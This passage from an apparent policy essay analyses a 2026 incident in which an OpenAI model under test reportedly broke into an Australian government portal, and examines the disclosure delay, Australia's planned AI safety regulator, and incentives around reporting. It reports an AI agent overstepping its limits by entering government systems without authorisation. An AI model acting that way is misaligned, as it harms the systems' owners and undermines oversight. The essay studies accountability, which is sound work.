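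The delay was 92 days in Australian time. About 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, another 29 passed before it sent the email, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. A legal duty to report incidents at once could have cut most of the 29 days, but only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54.

In both cases the victim learned from the developer whose model was involved. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack, but Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed anything in twelve weeks. If Australia had promised in advance to penalise the United States for every such break-in, it would not have known to act until OpenAI disclosed this one.

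### Pressure on the company

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He had spoken that day to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He set up a taskforce to review the incident, referred it to a parliamentary committee on AI, and sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate. The headline of Combs (2026), *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, suggests he sounded firm.

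OpenAI responded within days with *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologising for the break-ins and for its handling of them. The company also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Albanese's tone softened after the apology, and he told reporters that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). On 2 October the company disclosed a break-in at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

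Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary committee. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney instead and began his evidence on 6 October with an apology. The journalist Jonathan Pearlman's article *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) lists the changes Kwon described. OpenAI would tell victims immediately, even if it had only partial information, and keep them updated. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely. Kwon also said OpenAI would support laws requiring companies to report such breaches.

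Australian pressure doesn't account for all of OpenAI's response. OpenAI had begun searching its old tests because of Hugging Face, before anyone in Canberra knew there was a problem. It was also under pressure from a competitor, Anthropic, whose head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". But Kwon presented the promise of immediate notice as a lesson from the Australian case, and it directly answers Albanese's main complaint, so Australian pressure probably contributed to that promise.

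That promise was also easy to keep. Sending a government a prompt email takes an AI developer almost no effort. Closer monitoring takes more, but it needn't delay a new model by much. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the same pressure could have made OpenAI give up something valuable, such as testing its strongest models with internet access.

### What OpenAI had to lose in Australia

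OpenAI had been building up its Australian business for months. In December 2025 it launched a national programme with local partners to train workers and support computing infrastructure, its first such programme in the Asia-Pacific (OpenAI, 2025). It also opened an office in Sydney, and Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company’s ‘code red’ call* reported that Australia was among its ten largest markets for paid subscriptions. AI companies also see Australia as a good place for data centres because of its land and renewable energy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

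Public opinion made that business vulnerable. In an August survey, before the disclosure, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. When voters already distrust AI, a company that wants permission to build data centres can't easily ignore an angry prime minister.

Canberra also had something to lose, because it wanted American AI companies to invest in Australia. Albanese kept saying that AI offered large benefits even as he criticised OpenAI. A government less dependent on such investment might have threatened to suspend OpenAI's services until the company could account for its other tests.

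### The rules Australia plans

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the taskforce's review and announced an AI safety regulator. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. It plans to introduce the necessary law in 2027.

The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government rapidly of incidents, and maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. The last requirement matters most in a case like this one because OpenAI never offered the June model to customers, so a rule limited to products on sale would not have covered it.

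Australia would in effect be using access to its market to regulate tests in American data centres. Its regulator couldn't inspect those data centres without the company's consent, so it would have to rely on outside evaluators and the company's own reports. If the evidence from these sources wasn't good enough, it could refuse or withdraw the company's permission to operate in Australia.

The government hasn't said how large the financial penalties would be, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report. It is also considering criminal law, and under one option a developer would commit an offence if its model did harm that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. This resembles due diligence, but the duty would fall on the company, not its home state.

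OpenAI won't face criminal penalties for the June break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that relays Guardian reporting. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that executives should be criminally liable because AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

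A ban on operating might cost a developer more than a fine, but a country of 27 million people can threaten only a limited share of a global company's business. Suppose a developer is worth $500bn and 2% of that value depends on Australia. If a break-in were certain to lead to a permanent ban, the developer would lose $10bn. That is less than the $15bn it had to expect to lose per crossing, in the earlier invented example, before it would spend $150m a year on extra care. If countries that account for another 3% of its value followed Australia's lead, the loss would rise to $25bn, which would be enough even if the chance of a ban were only 70%. Australia therefore has good reason to persuade other importing countries to adopt the same standards.

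### Punishing a company that confesses

The planned penalties also risk discouraging developers from reporting break-ins, and Australia knew about this one only from OpenAI. If the regulator fined developers A$20m for each break-in they reported, and outsiders discovered only one in twenty unreported break-ins, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed A$400m for reporting to be cheaper on average.

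The reviewers seem to have noticed this. They recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines and explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. The protections would be modelled on existing Australian rules that restrict how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. A developer that reported a break-in promptly might then face little or no penalty for the break-in itself, while one that concealed it would face a heavy penalty.

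But protecting companies that disclose break-ins weakens their incentive to prevent them if they can escape punishment every time by reporting promptly. The proposed offence of failing to take reasonable steps would partly address this, provided prosecutors could prove carelessness without relying on the company's own protected report.

A threat against the United States would give Washington a similar reason to discourage its developers from admitting such incidents. OpenAI itself wrote to Services Australia, but a government under threat might require its developers to ask permission before contacting another state.

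### What Australia asked of Washington

Australia asked nothing of the US government in the public documents that set out its response. Albanese's opening statement in New York dealt with OpenAI, Altman and Australian agencies. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, and its *Terms of Reference* cover the obligations of AI firms and whether Australian law does enough to deter AI-driven cyber incidents. They mention Australia's work on common international standards for reporting incidents, but not the United States. In the November announcement, Albanese and three other ministers criticised the company's conduct, calling the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

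These documents don't rule out a private request to Washington. A diplomatic demand would be unlikely to appear in the terms of reference for a domestic review, and allies that share intelligence have many quieter ways to raise a problem. But if Canberra did press Washington, it kept that separate from its public campaign.

Australia had several reasons to go to OpenAI first. OpenAI held the records of the test and could change its procedures without new legislation. Australia also relies on the United States for its defence, and given Trump's tariff threats over foreign digital rules, a complaint to Washington could have turned into an argument about Australia's own rules. That argument may still happen, since most of the companies the new regulator would supervise are American. Australia has some experience regulating American companies, because its eSafety Commissioner has enforced a ban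 on social media accounts for children under 16 since December 2025, and several of the largest platforms are American.

Neither the Associated Press report of Albanese's November announcement nor Jonathan Pearlman's account of the October hearing mentions any US government action against OpenAI over the break-in. Both are mainly about Australia, so they are weak evidence of what Washington did. The House members who had questioned OpenAI about its agents were responding to the break-ins disclosed over the summer. Even if Washington tightened its supervision of OpenAI now, Australia might not be the reason, because OpenAI's agents had also got into American government websites.

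The timing was awkward for Washington. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, partly because it feared the models would help foreign hackers. Six days later, a model that OpenAI was testing got into an allied government's systems. The export order restricted who could use a model but did not address how a developer's own tests might affect people abroad.

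Neither Albanese's opening statement nor the terms of reference blames the United States for the break-in. Two reports by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relay only OpenAI's apology and Australia's plans, although the story offered an obvious chance to blame Washington. Since no government ordered the intrusion, a legal case against the United States would have to argue that it failed to supervise OpenAI with due diligence. That would have been difficult in June, because the break-in happened four weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and American officials could say they had had little warning.

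### If the harm had been greater

Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. The portal held statistics on topics such as spending, and the Associated Press reports that the information the model took has since become public. An apology and a promise of better procedures were a plausible settlement for an incident of this kind.

If the model had shut down hospitals, Australia would also have wanted compensation, and perhaps an immediate halt to similar tests until someone could explain what had gone wrong. OpenAI might have agreed to stop. If it had refused, Australia could have closed its market to the company, but only American authorities could have forced it to stop testing in the United States. Serious harm would therefore have been more likely to bring the United States into the dispute.

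### If the victim had been China

China would have had much less leverage over OpenAI than Australia did. The company doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in 2024 it began blocking developers there from using its models. It has no Chinese subscribers to lose and no plans for Chinese data centres that Beijing could refuse. A Chinese parliamentary committee could invite Kwon, but he would have little reason to go. Beijing would have to work mainly through Washington, so the outcome would depend on whether Washington passed the pressure on to OpenAI, a step Australia was able to skip.

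Beijing might also not believe the break-in was an accident. At Albanese's press conference, a journalist asked almost at once whether a state was behind the agent. Beijing would have more reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI has an agreement with the Pentagon, and China's security ministry accused the US National Security Agency in 2025 of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. A three-month silence followed by an email to a public mailbox would look more like a failed cover story than carelessness.

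The best evidence that an intrusion was accidental would be OpenAI's own record of the test, starting with the researchers' harmless question. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence. If a model entered Chinese government systems, OpenAI would be far more reluctant to show Chinese officials how an unreleased model had got past a government's defences, and Washington might forbid it. China might then treat the intrusion as an American operation and retaliate directly against the United States, even if it was an accident.

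The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September could help, because an early call from Washington would be more believable than a late one. But American officials can report only what they know, and no federal law required OpenAI to tell them about the June test. The company itself took almost two months to record the incident.

Washington would have more reason to worry about China's reaction than Australia's. China could restrict exports of rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need. It could also mistake an intrusion for an attack, which could start a dangerous exchange between nuclear powers. An American president might well order OpenAI to tighten its tests after such a scare, but he would be doing so while Beijing was accusing his government of espionage, which would make the order look even more like a concession.
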